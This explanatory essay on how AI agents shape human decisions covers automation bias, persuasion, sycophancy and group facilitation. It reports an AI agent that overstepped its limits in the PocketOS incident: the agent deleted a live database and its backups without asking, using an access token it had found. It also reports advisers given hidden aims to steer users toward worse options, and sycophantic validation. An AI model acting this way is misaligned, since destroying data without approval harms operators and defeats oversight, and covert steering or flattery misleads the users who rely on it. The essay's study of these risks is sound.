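Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people miss what an aid doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied these errors in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today reports that the volunteers without it did much better.

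The report *Automation* describes a study that compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid, rather than a general tendency towards complacency, caused the errors of omission. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how good people are without it. Suppose the aid flags a share f of all problems, and the person acts on every flag and notices a share x of the rest. Together they catch

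f + (1 − f)x

If an aid flags 80% of problems, someone who catches 60% on her own would catch 92% with it if she stayed just as alert, and still 80% if she relied on it entirely. But a colleague who catches 95% on her own would drop to 80% if she relied on it entirely. This may explain much of the contrast between the flight simulator and the Kenyan clinics. The volunteers seem to have done well with instruments alone, whereas Penda's clinicians made treatment errors in more than half of their visits without AI Consult.

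Recent evidence about omission with language models is less direct. Korom and colleagues compared AI Consult's final signal with the physicians' ratings:

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A clinician who took a green tick to mean that the treatment was right would have been wrong in about a third of cases. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but it probably also reassures them. However, this figure includes clinicians who never saw the signals, so it shows how many errors remain when the tool flags nothing, not whether the tick made anyone careless.

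Another result from the same study suggests that any such effect was small. In visits where the software ran only a few times, clinicians with and without access to it had similar rates of treatment errors, as rated by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. If clinicians with access had been less careful in these visits, they should have made more errors. This evidence is weak because the software also runs less often in simple visits, where there is less to miss.

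People may also neglect optional work that an agent doesn't bring up. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied 11 teaching assistants who could choose whether to write comments on students' answers. After they graded an answer, software randomly did or didn't show them a draft comment. They were 10.8 percentage points more likely to give feedback when they saw a draft, even though they spent slightly more time on those answers overall. Because all the teaching assistants used the software, the experiment can't show whether they gave less feedback on the other answers than they would have without it.

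Errors of omission also affect when an agent should interrupt. Suppose that missing a drug conflict does 10 units of harm, a needless alert does 1, and a clinician who gets no alert notices 60% of conflicts. An alert helps only with the 40% she would have missed, so b is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. If she comes to notice only 20% on her own, because she pays less attention or her skills have faded, b rises to 8 and the threshold falls to 0.11. The agent should now interrupt her more often, which may give her even less reason to look for herself. To detect this, the clinic would have to review visits in which the agent raised no alert. Swedish screening checks for missed cases by counting interval cancers, but that takes two years.

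## Persuasion: how an agent's recommendation becomes a person's decision

Once an agent has a person's attention, it usually recommends something, and the person often agrees. For example, an agent might recommend holding an invoice because the price is 12% above the order, and the manager holds it. The manager can come to agree in quite different ways.

The reason may have persuaded her, if she decided that the price difference justified a delay. One way to test this is to remove the reason but keep the recommendation. If the reason did persuade her, she should release the invoice once she learns that the firm agreed to the new price last week, even though the agent still proposes to hold it.

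She may instead have deferred, adopting the agent's option because the agent recommended it, without weighing the reasons. In that case, a packet containing only the word "hold" would have had the same effect. This can be tested by keeping the recommendation but removing the argument, or replacing it with a weak one, and seeing whether her decision changes.

Anchoring is the tendency to decide close to the first figure or proposal, whoever put it forward. A manager might settle a disputed bill for £7,500 if the agent first suggests £8,000, but for £5,500 if it first suggests £5,000. A researcher can test for anchoring by replacing the agent's figure with one the manager knows to be arbitrary, such as the last four digits of the invoice number. If her answer still moves towards that figure, neither the agent's argument nor her trust in the agent can be the cause.

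At work, a recommendation and its reasons nearly always arrive together, but experiments can separate them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes three chatbots built around each participant's values. One bot matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants saw the bots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas, then chose which bots they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act on their behalf. Someone who lets a bot act for her because its decisions suit her, even though its reasons don't, is prepared to defer to it.

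### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People who use agents for expert work tend to assume that they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumption as the agent writing the code while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested it with 50 professional analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

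The analysts evaluated an advisory service for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to everyone or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices, all with two defensible options, before recommending anything. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article about the trial, gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each:

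| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't, or compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
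| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Any of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice, and make the strongest case the data would support. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could back down if the evidence clearly went the other way. Another coin flip decided which final recommendation it would favor.

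Analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the lean had made no difference. They picked option A about 86% of the time when the agent leaned toward A and about 14% of the time when it leaned toward B. The gap of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83) gives a counterfactual measure of real authority of 0.72. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the lean determined 72% of the choices. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and about half of those happened to match the lean, which accounts for the rest of the 86%.

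The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it leaned against. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the gap at 17 points (p = 0.069), so a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. They also estimated that the lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own numbers, but this could also be chance (p = 0.110).

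By that stage, however, earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 1%. An analyst who has accepted the agent's advice on how to measure productivity has more or less chosen her recommendation, because the measure determines whether the service meets the board's threshold. This explains how the four earlier leans could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, even though the agent's last piece of advice had an uncertain effect. The 82% excludes analysts who proposed a compromise, such as running the service for another year.

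### Persuaded, deferring or anchored

On 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). This German account of the trial interprets the result mainly as anchoring. On 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. That looks like deference, but an analyst convinced by a good argument might also have had nothing to ask.

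Anchoring on the agent's opening proposal can't be the whole explanation. In 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent said anything about it. When the agent then disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave it to the agent to carry out. The agent wrote the code and argued for changing two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

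That reply followed a detailed argument, so the person may have been convinced, even though the reply sounds like deference. Every other recommendation in the trial also came with an argument, so the design can't separate people who were convinced from people who deferred. It could have if some of the agents had named an option without defending it.

The analysts' own explanations don't settle the matter either. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their choices correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them had guessed that the agent's views were assigned.

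The 15% figure is less damning than it may sound, because the questions asked for reasons, and someone who learned a good reason from a textbook wouldn't normally name the textbook. A person can also make an argument her own by thinking it through. Still, *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, and the figures support that. The analysts' confidence didn't indicate how much the AI had influenced them either. Those who followed every lean averaged 71, and those who resisted at least once averaged 73, on a scale where 0 meant no better than a coin flip and 100 meant staking their professional reputation.

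Expertise didn't clearly help. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a shorter news report, says that experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The Transmitter describes an older experiment with a similar result that didn't involve AI. Estate agents who were given property listings with manipulated prices anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, mostly denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement.

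### An agent under orders, and fewer serious flaws

The 72-point gap was measured with an agent that had a firm view and instructions to promote it. Most agents have no such instructions, so their influence could be smaller. They aren't neutral, though, since even without a hidden lean, the same agent chose the same options in most runs. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They might have resisted more in a field where they had worked for years.

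Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Researchers register such plans so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking answer, and registering late gives weaker protection. The 72-point gap seems too large to depend on the choice of analysis, but the estimates for the final recommendation are more sensitive to it.

There is also a case for using the agent. Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI, and reviewers checked all the analyses without knowing which had used the agent. They found serious flaws in the methods or code of 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI and only 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The difference in flaws is too large to attribute to chance, but the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed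 from the others in skill or effort. A board would probably accept some influence from an agent's lean in return for an analysis without serious flaws.

Some ways of using agents don't reduce errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who attempted a data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker ones may have delegated more. Still, the result suggests that the low error rate in the Greenfields trial depended partly on the task, and perhaps on what the analysts checked.

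### Whether following good advice gives up authority

Research on overreliance usually measures whether people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this standard needs a correct answer, which their four choices didn't have. An analyst who followed every lean made no mistake by this standard, but that doesn't settle whether she lost anything.

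An analyst who adopts an agent's recommendation may not have lost any power over the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that deference isn't a problem in itself. It defines a person as lacking power in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device has lost a skill but no power. Likewise, an analyst with no opinion about how to weight farms, who hears an honest argument for counting them equally, may end up with accurate beliefs and a sound analysis. If a colleague had made the same argument, nobody would say that the colleague had taken over. Many of the analysts probably had no view yet when the agent gave its own, so the agent didn't change their minds.

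The opposing answer starts from the board, which wanted an analyst's judgement. Counting every farm equally makes a smallholder matter as much as the largest producer in the cooperative, while weighting by production lets the large farms dominate the result. The choice depends partly on whom the cooperative exists to serve, but in this trial it was made by coin toss, which neither the analysts nor a real board would knowingly have done. The definition that Sharma and colleagues use can also support this answer, since a value judgement that an analyst picked up from an agent's hidden instructions may not be authentically hers.

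Whether an analyst who accepts an agent's recommendation has given up her authority seems to depend on how she came to agree and on who was relying on her. If she weighed the argument and accepted it, she used her authority, even if the argument she heard was chosen at random. If she would have accepted either option without thinking, she has given up little that she cared about, but the board has lost an independent judgement that it believes it received. That loss is more serious when the choice affects whose interests count than when it concerns only technique.

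The defence of deference also assumes that the advice is good, and people can't always tell whether it is. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The 233 participants rated four options before and after a conversation about an everyday decision, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. One option was best for the scenario. The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring a worse one by roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The Greenfields agent argued honestly for options that an expert could defend, so its analysts had less reason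 to be suspicious.

### Sycophancy: when the agent adopts the person's view

A person can also influence the agent. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. If a manager mentions that an invoice looks fine and then asks a sycophantic agent to check it, the agent repeats her opinion, which then appears to have independent support. She still controls the outcome, but she no longer has an independent check on her judgment. An evaluator can detect sycophancy by changing only the view that the user expresses about a case and seeing whether the agent's recommendation changes too.

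Sharma and colleagues trace the tendency partly to training. Developers have commonly asked people to rate a model's replies, then trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings. They then rewarded the assistant for replies that the preference model scored highly. If people like to hear that they are right, the assistant learns to tell them so. The ratings also mostly reflect what people like at the time, which may differ from what they are glad of later.

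Sycophancy doesn't always appear in technical work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question on which human research teams had disagreed. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major source of that disagreement. When two coding agents received a prompt containing an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The prompt changed some of their choices about method, but not in the pattern found among human researchers with that belief. A line in a prompt is probably weaker pressure than a user who keeps arguing, so this doesn't rule out sycophancy over a long session.

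To see what happens in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each for its potential to disempower the user, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the three kinds of distortion with someone who is deciding whether to quit a job:

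| What may become distorted | Example | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant misleads her about her suitability for other roles | about 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | She starts to put title and pay above the creative work she really values | about 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | She sends a cover letter, drafted by the assistant, that leaves out what motivates her | about 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |

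For beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which users offered speculative theories and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". For values and actions, users often asked what they should do or write and accepted the answer with little resistance. Some sent the assistant's messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. Anthropic concludes that people mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily and the assistant went along, so reducing sycophancy would be necessary but not enough.

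Users' ratings make the problem harder to train away. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that weren't really theirs, but stayed above average when they appeared to have acted on false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, which the researchers couldn't explain. People choose whether to leave a rating, so the rated conversations may not be typical.

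The study measured potential for harm, mostly without seeing what users did next. It also provides little evidence about agents at work. Rates of potential harm were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at nearly 10%, and close to zero in software development. But the study had first excluded purely technical conversations, on the grounds that disempowerment was essentially irrelevant to them. The Greenfields analysts were doing this kind of technical work when they used a coin toss to decide which farms counted.

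### Remedies for one-sided advice

Many suggest that people state their own view before they hear the agent's. KIberblick recommends writing a short note before the first prompt, so that any anchor is the person's own. The best available evidence comes from the 38 cases in which an analyst had already expressed a preference. In those cases, the agent's lean made a difference of about 54 percentage points (60% versus 6%), compared with 72 points across all the choices. So having a view may offer some protection, but clearly not much. Even that is uncertain, because these analysts weren't chosen at random and may have cared more about those choices to begin with.

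Anthropic's researchers also propose that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. This could backfire with a sycophantic agent, which could then repeat the user's view back to her. The Greenfields agent had a fixed lean, so it couldn't simply agree with the analyst. Writing her initial view in a private note avoids the problem and lets the user compare it with her final view.

Another proposal is to have the agent make the best case for each option. This would address the cause to which Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence, "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative. But every agent in the trial argued for one side, so the trial doesn't show whether hearing both would help. An agent that favours one option might also write a weaker case for the other, and a person new to the subject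 wouldn't notice. Researchers could test the remedy by repeating the coin flips, requiring half of the agents to argue for both options, and measuring whether the 72-point gap shrinks.

A reviewer who looks only for errors won't catch this kind of influence, because neither option is wrong. KIberblick therefore suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person examined. Turner would use the agent's standing instructions to have it list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might have chosen differently. Before he puts his name to the conclusion, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change it.

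The Greenfields analysis involves four choices with two options each, so the agent could run all 16 versions. If the service cleared the board's threshold in 15 of them, the agent's leanings would hardly matter. If it did so in eight, the board would learn that the recommendation depended on choices the board might prefer to make itself. This approach doesn't require the analyst to resist a good argument, or even to notice that she has heard only one side. But it covers only the listed choices. If the agent makes a fifth without mentioning it, all 16 versions will contain the same hidden decision.

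## Group sessions: one agent among several people

The Greenfields analysts each worked alone with an agent. When several people decide together, an agent can also affect what they tell one another. Suppose a panel of three is choosing whom to hire, with an agent in the meeting's chat. The agent can post to the whole panel or write privately to one member. A private note that prompts the quietest interviewer to mention a bad reference could affect the panel's choice more than anything the agent tells the whole panel.

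The panel also has to decide whose instructions the agent follows when the chair and a junior member want different things, and who writes up what the panel agreed.

### Drafting what a group agrees on

Two 2024 studies added a language model to group discussions, one as a devil's advocate and the other as a mediator. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added the devil's advocate to groups that were already getting recommendations from an AI model. They found some evidence that groups relied on those recommendations more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people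 deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

People use the Habermas Machine in groups of about five, without talking to each other. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might jointly accept, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system runs a simulated election on those predictions to choose which drafts to show the members. They rank these drafts and privately criticise the winner, and the system then writes new versions for them to rank.

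Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. The human mediators were ordinary participants who received some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

Members had some control over the result. In another experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements, and groups ranked those statements higher. However, members could only choose among drafts the system had selected, which gave it the same kind of power as an agent that draws up a recruiter's shortlist.

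Members' views also moved closer together after mediation, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. More people moved towards the majority position than away from it, even though the revised statements included criticisms from the minority. Outside judges thought the machine captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but they saw no clear difference in whether the minority's view appeared.

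In most meetings, nobody ranks alternative drafts of the agent's summary. If a summary halfway through a hiring discussion names two "leading" candidates, the panel may not return to the third. If only the chair can correct the summary, she gains control over the record. If everyone gets the summary before the vote, the third candidate's supporter can at least object in time.

### When to speak, and to whom

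An interruption in a group takes time from everyone who sees it, so Horvitz's rule for one user needs adjusting. Suppose that at most one person in a group of n needs help, with probability p. Let b be the benefit to her, and c the cost to each person who doesn't need it. On average, n − p people don't, so a public message is worthwhile when

pb > (n − p)c

or

p > nc/(b + c)

With b at 9 and c at 1, the threshold is 0.1 for a private message and 0.5 for a public message to five people. But if the whole group needs the same help, such as a summary of a muddled discussion, the benefit also grows with the size of the group, and the threshold for a public message falls to 0.1.

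This suggests that agents should give personal help privately, but it leaves out the value of everyone knowing what the agent has told the others. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested both private and shared help on 138 groups of three. Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In this hidden-profile task, all members had some facts in common, and each also had facts the others couldn't see. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so two members had to give up the candidate their information favoured before the group could agree on the right one.

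Whenever someone posted a message, a language model scored from 0 to 100 how much it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, the system wrote that type of message. It discarded the message if somebody posted again in the meantime, because the discussion might have moved on. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't favour the right answer.

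| | No agent | Private messages to each member | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that all chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts shared about that candidate, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The two versions may have worked differently. Only the public agent clearly increased the number of private facts members shared about the right candidate. Groups with private agents repeated commonly known facts roughly half as often as groups without an agent, after adjusting for the amount of discussion. Members liked the public agent better on seven of eight measures, and some with private agents complained that everyone got different messages. Since the private version was no more accurate, the public one seems the better choice for a group like this.

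Getting people to share more information doesn't always change what they decide. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a harder hidden-profile task, choosing a city to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but the full set favoured Eldoron. Some groups had an AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

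The AI facilitator made discussions more equal. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. It addressed members by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without help did. But only 23% of its groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

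Missing facts can't explain all of these failures. If groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator would have chosen Eldoron. So at least 40% of these groups mentioned enough facts to choose Eldoron but still chose another city. Across all the groups, decisions followed the facts about Myloria, their initial favourite, more closely than those about Eldoron.

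That may also be why the two experiments had conflicting results. The hiring groups started out divided, so no wrong candidate had majority support. They also had an explicit rule for identifying the best candidate, and their agent argued for alternatives and ran on a newer model. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

### A junior among seniors

Members of the groups just described had no power over one another, which is unusual in a workplace. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups with unequal power in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 96 people to senior or junior roles, with three seniors and one junior in each of 24 groups. The instructions pushed seniors towards a cautious option and the junior towards a bold one. Seniors also believed they would decide whether the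 junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them carried a risk.

Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of two agents. The first agent posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. The second did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to protect the junior, because nobody could tell that a person in the group disagreed.

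| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Agent's own counterarguments | Agent also reposts the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The secret channel made juniors feel worse and less influential, and the interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A senior who disagrees with a junior colleague may feel obliged to reply, but can ignore software without being rude. The junior then watches the group pass over her argument and can't defend it without revealing that it was hers.

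Juniors were happier with the agent that argued independently, but it didn't clearly increase their sense of influence. Seniors got the outcome they wanted in about 80% of decisions across the experiment. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, an earlier 2025 report on a similar agent, quotes a junior who felt less alone in disagreeing and another who saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. An agent can apparently make dissent more comfortable without making it more effective. The evidence is thin, since each agent worked with only about a dozen groups of strangers playing roles. A junior with real expertise and an established reputation might do better speaking under her own name, or might have more to lose by doing so.

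### Whose instructions the agent follows

The reworded messages also misled the seniors about whose view they were reading. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes four ways for an agent's words to reach a group. A member can pass on what the agent wrote or disclose only part of it, and the agent can reword a member's message before the others see it or manage the exchange between members directly. A member who passes on the agent's words decides what the others see, but when the agent posts them itself, its instructions matter more, and readers may not know who gave those instructions.

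In the experiments, researchers wrote the main instructions. Alsobay and colleagues told their facilitator to make sure everyone spoke and to track pros and cons. In a workplace, the employer, the meeting host and the participants may all want to instruct the same agent. This is becoming a practical problem as firms add shared assistants to their workspaces. Córdova and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude Tag as an example of this trend.

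Suppose an employer tells its agent to speak up whenever a hiring panel uses a criterion that wasn't in the advert. The chair tells it to stay silent until the vote. A junior member privately asks it to question the chair's favourite candidate without saying who asked. During the discussion, the chair praises that candidate's "polish", which wasn't in the advert. If the agent speaks, it disobeys the chair. If it waits, the panel may have decided before it hears the objection. And if it presents the junior member's question as its own, the others will think an impartial assistant has found a problem.

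A sensible arrangement might let the employer set limits that nobody in the meeting can override, such as the rule about criteria. The host would control the agenda and the timing of everything else. Any participant could openly question the agent or correct its summary, but nobody could secretly tell it what to argue. Banning secret instructions would remove a possible protection for juniors, although the version Lee and colleagues tested left them feeling less safe. A junior who fears retaliation might still want a confidential channel, perhaps to a person outside the meeting.

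Participants also need to see the agent's standing instructions. If the employer has told it to stress salary costs, hiring panels that start choosing cheaper candidates might otherwise think they have become more careful with money on their own.

### False consensus

False consensus here means agreement that looks like several independent judgements but comes from a single source. An analyst, a reviewer and a manager might each ask the same agent about a report and then approve it. The file would show three approvals, but all three may be based on the agent's judgement. Psychologists also use the term for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views.

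Separate copies of an agent don't solve this problem if they tend to make the same choices. Suppose an agent picks the same combination of options for the four Greenfields choices in 90% of its runs. Coin flips would produce any given one of the 16 possible combinations only about 6% of the time. If three analysts each followed a fresh copy of that agent, all three would arrive at the usual combination about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A board that commissioned three analyses to be safe could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

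The same concern applies to a mediator that serves many groups. Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the Habermas Machine tended to move in a similar direction on controversial issues. They checked whether bias in the AI explained the shifts and concluded that it didn't.

A group that follows one agent can still be right more often than a few people who judge independently. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of three reviewers finds it 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78% of the time. With five such reviewers, the figure is 84%. If everyone instead follows an agent that is right 80% of the time, the group is right 80% of the time, however many people vote. This is more accurate than three independent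 reviewers but less accurate than five.

The group can do better by giving the agent one vote and keeping the other votes independent of it:

| How the group votes | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers only | 78% | 84% |
| Every reviewer follows the agent | 80% | 80% |
| The agent has one vote, independent reviewers have the rest | 83% | 86% |

With three votes, the last row needs only two reviewers besides the agent, and it still does better than three reviewers who all follow the agent. The two reviewers would have to commit to their answers before seeing the agent's, and their mistakes would have to be unrelated to the agent's. Real reviewers rarely meet that standard even without AI, because they often share training, documents and a boss, so their actual figures would probably be lower than those in the table.

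False consensus also makes people too confident. When three independent reviewers are unanimous, they are right about 93% of the time, because all three being right (34.3%) is far more likely than all three being wrong (2.7%). Three reviewers who follow the agent are always unanimous, but they are right only 80% of the time. Someone who assumes they judged independently would expect them to be wrong in about one case in 14, but they are wrong in one in five.

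More agreement isn't necessarily false consensus. In the hiring experiment, groups with an agent were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since the agent didn't know the candidates' ratings and these groups were also right more often, the unanimous votes seem to have come from members combining what they knew.

Majority-vote calculations don't apply to choices like those in the Greenfields trial, because neither option was wrong. If three analysts had disagreed about whether to count every farm equally, the board would have learned that it had to decide whose interests mattered most, but it may never learn this if all three follow the same agent.

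## Acting and approving: what a human sign-off controls

A manager can reject an agent's bad recommendation, but if the agent can act without approval, its mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them. If Heath Ledger could release money itself, its manager might not learn of a mistaken payment until it appeared on a bank statement. Spinellis notes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that agents can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. An agent that misreads a date format could reschedule every unpaid invoice before the manager opens the first.

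An agent's average loss per action is its error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error, so a more accurate agent can do more harm. Suppose one agent puts 5% of invoices into the wrong payment run, and each mistake costs £5 to correct. The firm loses an average of 25p per invoice. Another agent sends only 0.5% of payments to the wrong account, but the firm never recovers the money and loses £2,000 each time, an average of £10 per payment. The second agent's error rate is a tenth of the first's, but its average loss is forty times as large.

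Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude made these judgements from individual actions, with little view of the surrounding systems, which often determine whether an action can be reversed. A deleted file, for example, can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere and somebody notices the loss in time.

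### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live production database and the recent backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says that a single API call to Railway, the firm that hosted the data, did all the damage in nine seconds.

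The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. It used an access token it had found, which was meant for managing web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* explains that PocketOS hadn't realised the token could delete data. Railway asked for no confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

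The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from off-site copies. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge warns that some details of the story come from the chatbot, and models can misreport why they acted. The excessive permissions and badly placed backups are problems whatever the agent's reasons were.

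Requiring approval of the plan probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion. A reviewer would have seen a routine job in staging, because the agent improvised the deletion later. Nobody could have been expected to notice the deletion and interrupt it within nine seconds, either. Requiring approval of each step might have worked, since a person could have refused the command. But they would have needed to recognise that the volume held production data, and the agent's request might not have made this obvious.

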